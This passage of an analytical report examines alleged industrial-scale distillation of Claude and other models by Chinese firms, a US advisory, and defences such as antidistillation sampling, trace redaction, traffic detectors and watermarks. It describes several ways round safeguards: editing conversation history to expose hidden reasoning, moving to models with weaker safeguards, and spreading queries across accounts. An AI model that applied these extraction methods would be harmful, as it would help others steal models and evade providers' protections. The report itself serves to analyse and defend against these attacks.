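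Real users also supply prompts that a copying company would otherwise have to write itself. Libon and colleagues distinguish the query budget from the number of different prompts the attacker has, and note that good prompts are costly to write at scale. Xiaomi allegedly avoided this cost by replaying its own users' conversations and coding sessions through Claude. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of its MiMo-V2-Pro model to attract more users, but its main evidence is that most of the replaying began as the trial was ending.

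The same problem would arise with agents that operate screens. A company that resells such an agent and runs the harness can record every screenshot and click, then use the records to train a surrogate. Its customers may not know that it keeps or sells these records. None of these reports describes such a sale.

### The joint advisory

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) called it the government's most detailed public account so far. The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Anthropic's September report covers the same companies except StepFun,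 plus Xiaomi and SenseTime.

The agencies say the six companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, starting no later than the end of 2024, and that the Chinese government probably knew. The advisory lists the models each company copied from and the skills it wanted. DeepSeek's list includes legal work, writing and agentic functions, and Moonshot's includes software engineering and mathematics. Alibaba's list includes creating images, which is a different skill from reading a screen.

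The advisory's entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot contain no logs or account numbers and don't explain how the agencies traced the traffic to either company. The agencies may be protecting their sources, but the entries don't show whether they had their own evidence or relied on what the American companies gave them. If they relied on the American companies, the advisory adds little independent support to Anthropic's reports.

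Some of the advisory's details are also inconsistent. It says that DeepSeek collected data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, and that R1 came out in early 2025. But its list of models DeepSeek copied from includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the collection dates would still be wrong. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model that anyone can download, so using it requires no deception.

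The agencies also say that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic reported the same month that only one distillation case involved a model of that class. The only attempt on Fable it described was by Zhipu, which gave up. The agencies may have had information that Anthropic lacked or left out, but the two accounts don't support each other on this point.

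The advisory recommends that American companies look for suspicious accounts, such as new ones that immediately use their full allowance or subscriptions with the traffic of a large business. It also recommends that they subtly alter the answers they send to suspected copiers, and compare their observations with those of other model providers, cloud companies and resellers. Altering answers is the riskiest of these measures for honest customers, because someone wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing it.

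### Account checks and shared intelligence

By February, Anthropic had tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the types copiers abused most often. It now also asks some customers to prove their identity, for instance when it sees signs of resale or of use from a country it doesn't serve, and bans those who fail.

Banning accounts one at a time achieves little because the networks that supply them are large. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests meant to copy a model with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic therefore tries to identify the organisation behind the traffic and then acts against everything it can link to that organisation.

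Companies share intelligence because each sees only its own part of a campaign. Before releasing its GLM-5.3 model, Zhipu allegedly collected solutions to hacking exercises from another American company's best model and used Anthropic's Claude mainly to grade them. The other company would have seen requests to solve exercises, while Anthropic would have seen mainly requests to grade answers. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. In an April 2026 memo, the White House promised that the government would also share information with American AI companies, as ASIS International reported in *Distillation AI Systems*.

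Zhipu had first tried to collect the solutions from Claude Fable. According to Anthropic, Fable's safeguards against hacking made the results worse, and Zhipu's employees switched to models whose safeguards they considered weaker. If a provider protects only its best model, copiers may therefore switch to its older models or to its competitors' models.

### What fell by up to 99 per cent

In October 2026, news reports said that Anthropic had cut distillation attacks on Claude by up to 99 per cent. The figure comes from the company's own post, *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), which says early evidence suggests a fall of "around 90 to 99%" in the data that copiers harvested. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, quotes the underlying measure, a 10- to 100-fold drop in the number of reasoning tokens extracted.

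Anthropic's figure measures how much of Claude's written reasoning copiers obtained. It doesn't count their attempts, which could have stayed the same or risen. It also doesn't cover final answers, purchased transcripts of those answers, or copying from other companies' models.

Reasoning had become the main target because it shows a student model how to work through a problem. Anthropic returns it to customers encrypted, and their software sends it back with the next request so that Claude can continue. Copiers had found that they could get Claude to print the reasoning as readable text by changing earlier parts of the conversation. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Preserved thinking*, the API now rejects such changes from new accounts on several models, and from all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On some models, only the account that produced the reasoning, or a linked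 account, can reuse it. This makes encrypted reasoning in a stolen transcript less useful, although the answers and tool calls are still readable.

Honest developers also have to adapt, because a harness that shortens an agent's history or changes its tools mid-task may now get an error. Anthropic also uses classifiers to block extraction attempts, and reports that less than 0.1 per cent of what they flag or check is a false alarm. If that rate applies to all honest requests, an agent that sends 10,000 could have up to ten blocked. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*.

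The 99 per cent figure probably reflects a real fall, because Anthropic closed specific routes that copiers had been using. But the company can count only the extraction it recognises. If copiers have found a method that its systems miss, the recorded total will fall just as if they had stopped.

A 99 per cent fall would still leave about 1.5 million of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, which could be a useful amount of data. Libon and colleagues used only 5,231 problems to train a small model on school mathematics. A company trying to match Claude across many kinds of work would need far more, but nobody has published an estimate of how much.

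### Replies from China

The Chinese embassy called the White House's accusation in April "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. Chinese officials were less dismissive in private talks in Chengdu in July. When American officials raised the matter, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments. This account comes from an unnamed US official quoted by Reuters in Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

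Much less information is available from the accused companies. Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's October statement. The lack of a response leaves Anthropic's account of the logs without a detailed challenge, but it is not an admission, particularly when a company may face sanctions.

For the same article, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. They show Chinese researchers using American models to answer questions and write code, companies building software to automate this, and Beijing encouraging distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. This evidence is valuable because it doesn't depend on the accusers' logs. It shows that the practice, which is legal in itself, is widespread, but it cannot confirm that a particular company ran a particular network of false accounts.

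Another objection is that American developers have no standing to complain, because they trained their own models on books, articles and websites without asking the writers. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit from authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The objection weakens the claim that copying is wrong whenever the owner hasn't agreed to it. It weakens complaints about stolen payment cards and false identities less, and it doesn't affect whether the campaigns took place.

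### Sanctions and chip controls

The US government has threatened penalties specifically for distillation. In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill on distillation, as Sokhansanj notes in a commentary for Lawfare. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and placement on the Entity List, which restricts a company's access to American technology, would be "on the table" for covert copying that amounted to theft. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), the government had not put any company on that list over distillation by 15 October.

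The measures that followed in November concerned chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a new rule restricts sales of American AI chips to outside data centres in countries under an arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries. The Commerce Department has also put Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex, on the Entity List, citing a risk that it would divert chips to unauthorised users. Alibaba told Global Times, in *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*, that Apex had never done so and that it would challenge the decision. Neither the listing nor Alibaba's denial addresses whether Alibaba copied Claude.

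### How much the accused models gained

The reports provide the strongest evidence on the volume of requests, which a provider can count directly. They also give good reasons to think that much of the traffic, especially the systematic attempts to extract reasoning, was meant for training. Outsiders can be less certain which companies were responsible, because they have to trust metadata that hasn't been published. The evidence is weakest on how much the copying improved the resulting models.

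SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to start and monitor training runs, so Anthropic's logs could show that training took place, but not how well the model would have performed without Claude's data. To find that out, someone would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the data and one without. Only the accused companies have what they need to do this for their own models.

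Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but the September report gives no scores or details of the experiments. Gudibande and colleagues' imitations of ChatGPT showed that gains depend heavily on the data. Written reasoning and coding sessions are probably much better training data than the broad conversations from which those imitations learned mainly style. But 151 million exchanges could contain many near-duplicates and failed extractions.

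A US testing centre rated Zhipu's GLM-5.3 the most capable openly available model at hacking, and Anthropic presents it as an example of what copying can do, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. But Zhipu also had its own training methods, public data on software flaws and another American company's model, so the rating doesn't measure the effect of copying alone.

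The joint advisory makes the strongest claim, calling distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which are evidence of how much effort the companies put into copying but not of how badly they would do without it. Computing power also matters. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to at least twelve if it loses all access to overseas computing. This forecast does not separate the effect of computing power from that of distillation, because a company needs chips both to train on copied answers and to develop a model without them.

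## Defences that withhold, alter or monitor an agent's output

Copiers can quickly replace accounts a provider bans. The provider can instead leave out parts of its answers or alter them to make them less useful for training, or it can check incoming requests for signs of copying. All of these measures can also hurt honest customers.

### Token probabilities and written reasoning

Many providers no longer return the token probabilities that once let customers copy a model's output layer. Probabilities are also better training data than answers alone. If an image classifier rates a photo as 70 per cent wolf, 28 per cent husky and 2 per cent lorry, a surrogate can learn that wolves look like huskies, which it would not learn from the label "wolf" alone. *ADS-C* (2026), a paper on protecting classifiers, cites evidence that destroying the information about the wrong answers removes most of the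 benefit of distillation. Without the probabilities, however, customers lose an indication of how sure the model was, which can help them decide which answers a person should check.

Written reasoning is harder to withhold because customers read it, so OpenAI, Google and Anthropic return a summary instead. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) tested whether summaries stop a surrogate from learning in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. Earlier studies had tested the surrogate straight after distillation, which trains it on the target's answers. Javaheri and colleagues added reinforcement learning before testing, in which the surrogate attempts many problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely. Real copiers probably do the same, since surrogates given both kinds of training performed best. Distillation increased the number of problems a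 surrogate could solve in many tries, and reinforcement learning made it more likely to succeed on the first.

The main test used an open model with 14 billion parameters as the target, so the researchers had its full reasoning for comparison. One model summarised the reasoning, and a weak second model expanded the summaries into complete solutions. A surrogate with 3 billion parameters initially did worse when trained on the expanded solutions than on the original reasoning, but after reinforcement learning there was essentially no difference. The expanded solutions only have to help the surrogate get started on problems it could not solve before, even if they differ from what the target wrote.

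The results were similar for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. The attack also worked on Gemini Flash 3.6, but Google had already fixed the weakness that let the researchers obtain full reasoning from the other two models, so they had no full Gemini reasoning for comparison. All these experiments used mathematics problems and small surrogates. The comparison also leaves out the easiest problems, on which the expanded solutions sometimes made a surrogate lose more of its existing abilities.

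If the result holds for larger models, the 90 to 99 per cent fall in extracted reasoning that Anthropic reports overstates how much harder copying has become. An attacker who expands summaries uses only text that the provider deliberately sends, so none of it would count as extracted reasoning.

A provider could make its summaries and answers vaguer to hinder copying, but this would also make them less useful to customers. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a researcher who asks for a proof. Someone trying to copy the model may send the same request, and a proof with missing steps is less useful to both. Summaries can still leave out passwords and access keys that a model repeats while it reasons.

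### Redacting execution traces

An agent's customers also need to know what it did. If they receive only a finished spreadsheet, they cannot tell which files the agent used or whether it checked its figures, and they have little information for finding the error if the result is wrong. A trace of the agent's steps can provide this information, but it can also reveal the agent's private skills.

In *RedAct*, Xu, He and Fung (2026) tried to separate the two. Their method assumes that the skill's owner controls what customers see. A language model reads the skill and lists the details worth protecting, such as formulas, thresholds, tool choices and checks. A person removes duplicates from the list, and another model then rewrites the trace, replacing those details with general descriptions but keeping the final answer, the evidence of tool use and the order of the steps. In a company valuation,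 for example, the redacted trace might show that the agent applied a discount rate but not which rate.

The researchers tested this on 75 long tasks, including DNA analysis and code review, with 154 skills and six commercial models. The models completed 45.2 per cent of the tasks without skills and 58.1 per cent with the original skills. The table shows how they did with help taken from the traces instead of the original skills.

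| What the attacker made from the traces | Tasks completed, raw traces (%) | Tasks completed, redacted traces (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skills written by one agent | 53.9 | 46.1 |
| Skills refined by several agents | 52.0 | 44.0 |
| A library of similar traces to use as examples | 50.1 | 43.4 |

On average, redaction removed almost all the benefit. A measure that gives partial credit for unfinished tasks shows the same, except on the 17 hardest tasks. On those, skills that one agent wrote from raw traces raised the partial-credit score by 6.5 points, and skills from redacted traces still raised it by 4.8. However, little of the progress made with redacted traces led to finished tasks, as the completion rate on hard tasks rose by only 1.5 points, compared with 6.3 with raw traces.

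An ordinary summary is a poor substitute for redaction guided by the list of protected details. When the researchers had a model rewrite Claude Opus 4.6's traces without the list, skills written from those traces kept about half of the original skills' benefit. Even with the list, 29.4 per cent of the protected details remained in the traces.

Redacted traces kept between 91.0 and 96.6 per cent of the audit evidence that Xu and colleagues counted, such as final answers, tool names and required data fields. Customers can therefore still see most of what the agent did, but they may not be able to judge whether it was right. For example, they cannot spot a wrong discount rate if the trace hides it. The scores of 0.643 and 0.804 from the paper's study with human raters measure how closely the raters agreed with one another, not how useful they found the traces.

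Redaction would probably be less effective against an attacker who chooses the agent's tasks. When Tsai and colleagues reconstructed skills by submitting carefully chosen cases, their best result was almost the same with and without the trace. Xu and colleagues tested only attackers who learn from traces that someone else has released.

Their tasks involved tools, code and files, whereas an agent that works on screens may leave the provider less to redact. If the customer runs the harness, the provider can withhold only the reasoning between the screenshots and the clicks. If the provider runs the harness, it could hide the screenshots and clicks as well, but customers would then have to trust the final report.

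### How antidistillation sampling chooses a word

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, let the provider weigh the quality of its answer against the harm to a surrogate at every token. The provider uses a small stand-in for the unknown surrogate, called the proxy, and draws each token x from the distribution

p(x) ∝ exp(log p_T(x) ÷ τ + λΔ(x)).

Here p_T(x) is the probability that the protected model (the teacher) assigns to token x, and τ is the temperature, which controls randomness. Δ(x) estimates how much training on x would harm the proxy, and λ is the weight the provider gives to that harm. When λ is zero, the rule is ordinary sampling.

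To estimate Δ, the provider first calculates g, the direction in which a small change to the proxy's weights θ would increase its errors on some task most quickly. Then

Δ(x) = [log p(x; θ + εg) − log p(x; θ)] ÷ ε,

where p(x; θ) is the proxy's probability for x and ε is a small number. In other words, a token is harmful if a slightly damaged proxy finds it more likely than the original proxy does.

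This works because training on a token moves the weights in the direction that makes the token more likely. If that direction is close to g, the training also makes the proxy worse at the task. Checking this directly would take a separate calculation for each of perhaps 100,000 tokens, but the formula gives the same information for all of them from two runs of the proxy, one with the original weights and one with the damaged weights.

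Suppose the teacher is choosing between three tokens at a temperature of 1. Token A begins a clear next step, B begins a correct but roundabout one, and C sends the explanation off course. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their Δ values are −1, 1 and 2. A's negative value means that training on it would help the proxy. With λ = 0.5, A's weight becomes 0.6 × e^−0.5 = 0.36, B's becomes 0.3 × e^0.5 = 0.49, and C's becomes 0.1 × e^1 = 0.27. Dividing each weight by their sum, 1.13, gives the new probabilities.

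| λ | A, clear | B, roundabout | C, off course | Average Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% | −0.10 |
| 0.5 | 32% | 44% | 24% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 12% | 46% | 42% | 1.17 |

A larger λ harms the surrogate more, but it also makes the teacher more likely to make mistakes. Customers are little affected only if enough tokens are like B, which reads acceptably but is poor training data.

### What happened to the explanations

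Savani and colleagues used a teacher with 7 billion parameters, and a proxy and a surrogate with 3 billion each from different model families. In one comparison, the teacher still answered 70 per cent of problems correctly, but training on its reasoning made the surrogate perform worse than it would have without that training. Raising the sampling temperature enough to do the same damage reduced the teacher's accuracy to 20 per cent.

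The published examples show what customers would see. At a setting where the teacher was 82.0 per cent accurate, its explanation of how much money a girl needs for a wallet is readable apart from a few slips, such as an unexplained reference to "Stingy Betty". At 70.8 per cent, a solution about a painter's income begins by repeating the word "fiber" and stating that the model can only help with a type of software request. It then solves the problem correctly, so a test that checks only final answers would count it as a success.

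*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports the same fault, including reasoning that switches to another language after an English question. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) found irregular words, incoherent structure and grammatical errors. Obvious damage can also help someone copying the model identify and discard the affected answers. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) therefore takes detectability into account and changes only a few influential passages.

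Allouah and colleagues had already shown that a surrogate can recover much of its lost accuracy by giving more weight to the most helpful answers. Reinforcement learning seems to undo the defence more completely. Javaheri and colleagues trained a surrogate with 0.5 billion parameters on answers from a teacher with 1.5 billion, using antidistillation sampling at three strengths. The three strengths lowered the teacher's accuracy by 10, 30 and 86 per cent of its original value. After reinforcement learning, the surrogates trained at the two lower strengths performed almost as well as one trained on unaltered answers, and better than one trained only with reinforcement learning. The highest strength did lasting damage to the surrogate, but it also made the teacher so inaccurate that customers would have had little reason to use it.

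### Retraining the last layer

Antidistillation sampling also slows the teacher down, because the proxy has to run alongside it. Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, avoid this by building the defence into the teacher. They retrain only its output layer. The training rewards correct answers, and it also rewards the teacher for choosing reasoning tokens with probabilities unlike those of a smaller proxy model. It leaves the tokens of the final answer out of this second goal. (The paper adds the difference between the two models to a loss that training minimises, which would make them more alike, so the plus sign is probably a mistake.)

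The table shows the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for a teacher with 7 billion parameters and two surrogates with about 1 billion.

| Test | Teacher | Llama surrogate | Gemma surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | +1.5 | −12.9 | −22.7 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | +0.8 | −20.8 | −20.4 |
| Science questions (ARC) | −2.4 | −18.9 | −31.7 |
| Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | −0.1 | −9.0 | −39.0 |

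The researchers had retrained the teacher only on school mathematics, so the effect carried over to other subjects. The meaning of the surrogates' losses is less clear, because the paper compares them in one place with surrogates trained on the unprotected teacher and in another with surrogates that had no such training. If the second description is right, the copier ended up with a worse model than it started with.

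The balance between the two goals is sensitive to the weight given to misleading a surrogate. At a third of the default weight, the teacher was almost unchanged but the protection was modest. At about three times the default, the accuracy of both the teacher and the surrogate fell nearly to zero. Li and colleagues also show a case, which they describe as rare, where the teacher reached the right answer through meaningless reasoning in mixed languages even at a workable setting. In a more typical case, the reasoning was coherent but full of doubts and unnecessary checks, which would raise the bill for a customer who pays by the token.

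A provider can keep both versions of the output layer and swap them, so it could use the altered one only for suspicious accounts. But changing the strength of the protection requires training another layer.

### Rewriting the reasoning afterwards

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, left the teacher model unchanged and had a second model rewrite its reasoning before the customer saw it. They automated the search for the best rewriting instruction. A language model proposed instructions, the researchers trained proxy surrogates on the rewritten reasoning, and the language model used the drops in the surrogates' accuracy to propose better instructions.

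The best instruction reduced a surrogate's accuracy by up to 61.3 per cent, leaving it below 20 per cent on both school and competition mathematics. The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3 per cent on school mathematics and 22 per cent on competition mathematics. In the same comparison, antidistillation sampling and DOGe reduced the surrogate's accuracy less and left the teacher less accurate.

Ma and colleagues attribute the teacher's improvement to the rewriting model correcting its mistakes. The rewriting model had about 120 billion parameters and the teacher had 7 billion, so the improvement is not a benefit of the defence itself. A company protecting its best model would have to use a weaker model for the rewriting, which might introduce mistakes, or pay to run the best model twice. Accuracy is also a poor measure of whether the explanation remains useful. For example, Allouah and colleagues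 found two-word explanations in the output of another rewriting defence.

Ma and colleagues tried two ways around their own defence, paraphrasing the rewritten reasoning and giving more weight to its key steps, and both made the surrogate worse. But the paraphrasing tool dated from 2021 and tended to destroy the structure of the reasoning, so a modern language model that rebuilt the missing steps might do much better. They did not test reinforcement learning after distillation, which defeated antidistillation sampling.

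### Altering clicks

Antidistillation sampling, DOGe and trace rewriting were all tested on written questions. *ADS-C* adapts antidistillation sampling to classifiers that return a probability for each label, and *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes an older defence that adds noise to the probabilities from image models. Neither approach transfers directly to an agent that returns a click, because its output contains no probabilities to change.

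Changing the click itself is risky. If a button is 32 pixels wide, a click moved 10 pixels from the centre still lands on it and still teaches a surrogate which button to press, while a click moved 20 pixels misses and may ruin the customer's task. A provider could instead vary the agent's route, for example by using a menu instead of its usual keyboard shortcut, but any route that works for the customer also gives the surrogate a working example. The methods above exploit a difference between the reasoning and the answer, and with a click the answer is the valuable part.

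### Comparing requests with ordinary traffic

Monitoring leaves answers unchanged until the provider has a reason to suspect someone. PRADA, an early detector designed for image classifiers in 2019, measured the distances between a customer's successive requests and raised an alarm when those distances stopped following their usual pattern. This method does not work for text. When Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) applied PRADA's original rule to written requests in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, it flagged 51.6 per cent of honest users and 49.0 per cent of attackers.

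Their own detector, from June 2026, compares a batch of requests with earlier ordinary traffic. Text from a copier may look harmless one request at a time, but a large batch can contain too much of one subject or style. The detector turns each request into a vector that represents its meaning, then measures the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, between the new batch X and an ordinary batch Y:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

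The function k measures the similarity of two vectors, from 1 when they are identical towards 0 as they move apart. The first term averages k over pairs of different requests within X, the second does the same within Y, and the third averages it over pairs with one request from each batch. If the average similarity is 0.3 both within and across the batches, the result is 0.3 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.3 = 0. If the new requests have an average similarity of 0.6 to each other but only 0.2 to the ordinary ones, and the ordinary ones still average 0.3 among themselves, the result is 0.6 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.5.

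The detector needs no examples of attacks. It compares ordinary batches with one another and sets the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of the resulting scores. It then scores a new batch by averaging its comparisons with 20 ordinary batches. An average varies less than a single comparison, which probably explains why the false alarm rate was well below the expected 5 per cent.

Liu and colleagues tested batches of 1,500 requests, using four published extraction methods and 14 pairings of attack and ordinary traffic.

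| Share of the batch sent by an attacker | Batches flagged (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3 |
| 5 per cent | 59.0 |
| 10 per cent | 93.7 |
| 25 per cent or more | 100.0 |

The detector works much better on large batches. In a test on five of the pairings, it caught 93.6 per cent of 1,500-request batches in which an attacker sent a tenth of the requests, but only 4.8 per cent of batches of 100. The accounts in Anthropic's February report sent an average of about 670 requests each, so a typical account would not have filled a batch of 1,500. The provider would have to pool requests from several accounts, and honest requests in the pool would dilute the attack. *ADS-C* and *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) both treat copying through many accounts as a central problem.

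An attacker can also choose requests that look more ordinary. In one such test, this reduced detection from 84 per cent to between 70 and 78 per cent when the attacker sent 5 per cent of the batch, but did not affect detection when the attacker sent 10 per cent or more. Choosing these requests also lowered the surrogate's accuracy from 76 to 67 per cent.

A greater weakness is that the detector needs a reference collection of ordinary traffic free of attack requests. When attack requests made up 5 per cent of the collection, the detector flagged 62.7 per cent of honest batches. A provider could have this problem if its old logs contain an undiscovered copying campaign.

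The 0.3 per cent false alarm rate also comes from an easy case, because the honest batches were random samples from the same collection as the reference traffic. On a real service, a law firm's requests differ from the average customer's because of the firm's work. The detector measures only whether traffic is unusual, so it cannot distinguish a specialist customer from someone stealing the model.

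### One copier among 10,000 accounts

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.3 per cent creates many false accusations when copiers are rare. Suppose a service has 10,000 accounts, one of which belongs to a copier, and each sends enough requests to fill one batch. The detector flags the copier and about 30 of the 9,999 honest accounts, so only about 3 per cent of alarms are correct. If the copier mixed in enough honest requests to lower the chance of detection to 59 per cent, the share of correct alarms would fall to about 2 per cent.

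Frequent checks produce more false alarms. If the provider checked every account once a day and each check had an independent 0.3 per cent chance of a false alarm, about 860 honest accounts would be flagged at least once in a month. Requiring two alarms in a row would eliminate nearly all of these if errors were independent, but a specialist's work that looks unusual on Monday will probably look unusual on Tuesday too.

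It helps more to narrow down the accounts first using other evidence, such as suspicious payment details. If one in 100 accounts with such details belonged to a copier, then among 10,000 of them the detector would flag all 100 copiers and about 30 honest customers, so 77 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

The right response depends on these numbers. Staff could review 31 accounts by hand or ask their owners for proof of identity. Banning all 31, or secretly sending them altered answers as the American agencies suggest for suspected copiers, would punish 30 honest customers to stop one copier.

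Javaheri and colleagues consider groups of related requests a more promising target than single answers, because one request for a proof does not show why the customer wants it. Groups could also expose copiers who have the model grade another model's work instead of collecting its own answers. Related requests are hard to find while the copying is still going on, however, since existing systems probably detect most campaigns only afterwards.

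Liu and colleagues tested only the text of requests, and they list multi-turn conversations and requests that involve tools among the gaps. A detector for screen agents would need a different definition of ordinary traffic. A screen agent sends a series of nearly identical screenshots during any normal task, so a detector trained on chat messages might mistake legitimate use for systematic copying.

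### Letting the copier collect planted knowledge

The defence in *Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) responds to suspicious requests by wasting the copier's query budget. Dai and Dong prepared 1,500 questions and answers for each subject, all true but of little practical use. The medical set includes humoral pathology, the old theory that illness comes from an imbalance of bodily fluids. Each topic leads to at least three others in the set and to nothing outside it.

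When a session looks suspicious, the system adds a sentence to its normal answer that mentions one of a set of planted topics. An extraction program that chooses its next question from the names and terms in the last answer then asks about that topic, receives a true answer that mentions more planted topics, and continues asking about them. In a 200-query test, over 90 per cent of the program's queries after detection were about planted topics.

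The target was GPT-4.1 and the surrogate was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. With a budget of 500 queries, the planted topics lowered the surrogate's agreement with the target, a measure of fidelity, on all five tests.

| Test | Agreement without the defence (%) | Agreement with the defence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, MedQA | 62.3 | 54.1 |
| Medicine, MedMCQA | 50.2 | 42.8 |
| Finance, FinQA | 28.4 | 25.7 |
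| Finance, ConvFinQA | 37.8 | 31.2 |
| Law, CaseHOLD | 41.5 | 35.3 |

Agreement between the surrogate and the target fell by 6.2 points on average, so most of it remained. Some of that agreement would exist without copying, because both models can already answer many medical and legal questions correctly.

How well the defence works depends heavily on how the copier chooses questions. On MedQA, the fall was about 8 points for a program that follows up on answers, about 4 for one that picks the most informative questions from a prepared list, and close to zero for one that works through a fixed list. A copier can also weaken the defence by dividing the queries among sessions, because suspicion builds up separately in each one. With 20 sessions, the fall was only 1.1 points, within the margin of error.

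Dai and Dong report that none of 8,242 harmless test questions triggered the defence. However, their formula raises the suspicion score as a session continues. The score starts at 0.20, gains 0.15 if the question has at least eight tokens, and gains up to 0.35 more as the number of questions grows. With the settings for a 500-query attack, a customer would cross the threshold of 0.6 at about the 180th question of that length, whatever the subject. An agent that sends 20 written requests per task would reach the threshold in nine tasks. Dai and Dong also found that 95 per cent of heavy users' scores were at most 0.57, which suggests that their sessions were shorter.

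A false alarm does little harm in a chat, where the customer sees one irrelevant sentence. It could do more harm in an agent, whose harness may pass that sentence to the next step as if it were part of the work. Dai and Dong tested only written questions and answers. Someone copying a screen agent could choose websites and tasks in advance, so a planted topic would not affect what they asked for next. The attack that Tsai and colleagues used on hidden skills might be easier to mislead, because each new task depends on the results of earlier ones.

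## Marks and fingerprints that show a model was copied

A provider that fails to stop copying may still be able to prove it afterwards. The provider has to show that the suspect model's developer either trained it on outputs from the provider's model or built it from that model's weights. Customers of a hosted model don't get its weights, so the second case mostly arises when someone downloads an open model, modifies it and sells access to it in breach of its licence.

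A fingerprint that identifies modified copies of a model may not identify models distilled from it. Huang and colleagues tested seven fingerprinting methods designed for language models on 64 models that they had distilled from other models. All seven did about as well as chance, with AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.51. One of them, HuRef, had scored 0.98 on modified copies. HuRef fails on distilled models because it compares weights, and a distilled model has its own.

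Provenance marks are statistical signals in a model's outputs. A provider usually adds them while the model generates text, so the weights contain no trace of them, and someone who steals the weight file can run the model without the marks.

### How a surrogate inherits a mark

The most common kind of mark makes certain words more likely. Before the model generates each token, the provider's software combines the last few tokens with a secret key, uses the result to pick a random set of "green" tokens, and slightly raises their logits. The green set changes with the preceding tokens, so a reader without the key sees no pattern.

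Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, marked a quarter of the vocabulary as green at each step and added 3 to the green tokens' logits. This multiplies each green token's weight by e³, about 20. A model that would otherwise choose a green token 25 per cent of the time then chooses one 87 per cent of the time. The rise is usually smaller in practice, because often only one or two words fit.

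A surrogate trained on this text learns that certain words are unusually common after certain pairs of tokens. Sander and colleagues call such text radioactive because it contaminates any model trained on it. The trace is faint because each pair has its own green set, and the surrogate can learn only the sets for pairs it saw in training. The owner therefore has to prompt the suspect model so that those pairs recur.

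### Counting the favoured words

Suppose half of all tokens are green at each step, and the owner scores 10,000 of the suspect's tokens. A model that had never seen marked text would choose about 5,000 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 50. If the suspect chooses 5,200, its count is four standard deviations above that average. The p-value, which is the probability of a count at least this high without any marked training data, is about 0.00003.

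The same 52 per cent would be weak evidence of copying in a smaller sample. With 520 green tokens out of 1,000, the count is 1.3 standard deviations above the expected 500, and the p-value is about 0.1. A p-value is also not the probability that the suspect is innocent. An owner who tests 1,000 innocent models and accuses any with a p-value below 0.001 should expect to accuse one.

These calculations assume that each scored choice is new evidence. This assumption can fail because the owner's questions often contain marked text, and a model may repeat phrases from them. When Sander and colleagues ignored this, a model with no marked training data got an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰. When they excluded repeated combinations and those already in the question, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected for such a model.

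### How much marked text is enough

Sander and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter Llama model write 100,000 instructions with answers and trained an older Llama model of the same size on them. They varied the share of the training text that carried the mark.

| What the owner has | Suspect's weights available | Only the suspect's text available |
|---|---|---|
| The answers it sent to the copier | p below 10⁻³⁰ with 1% marked | p below 10⁻¹⁰ with 1% marked |
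| No record of those answers | p below 10⁻⁵ with 5% marked | p below 10⁻⁵ with about 10% marked |

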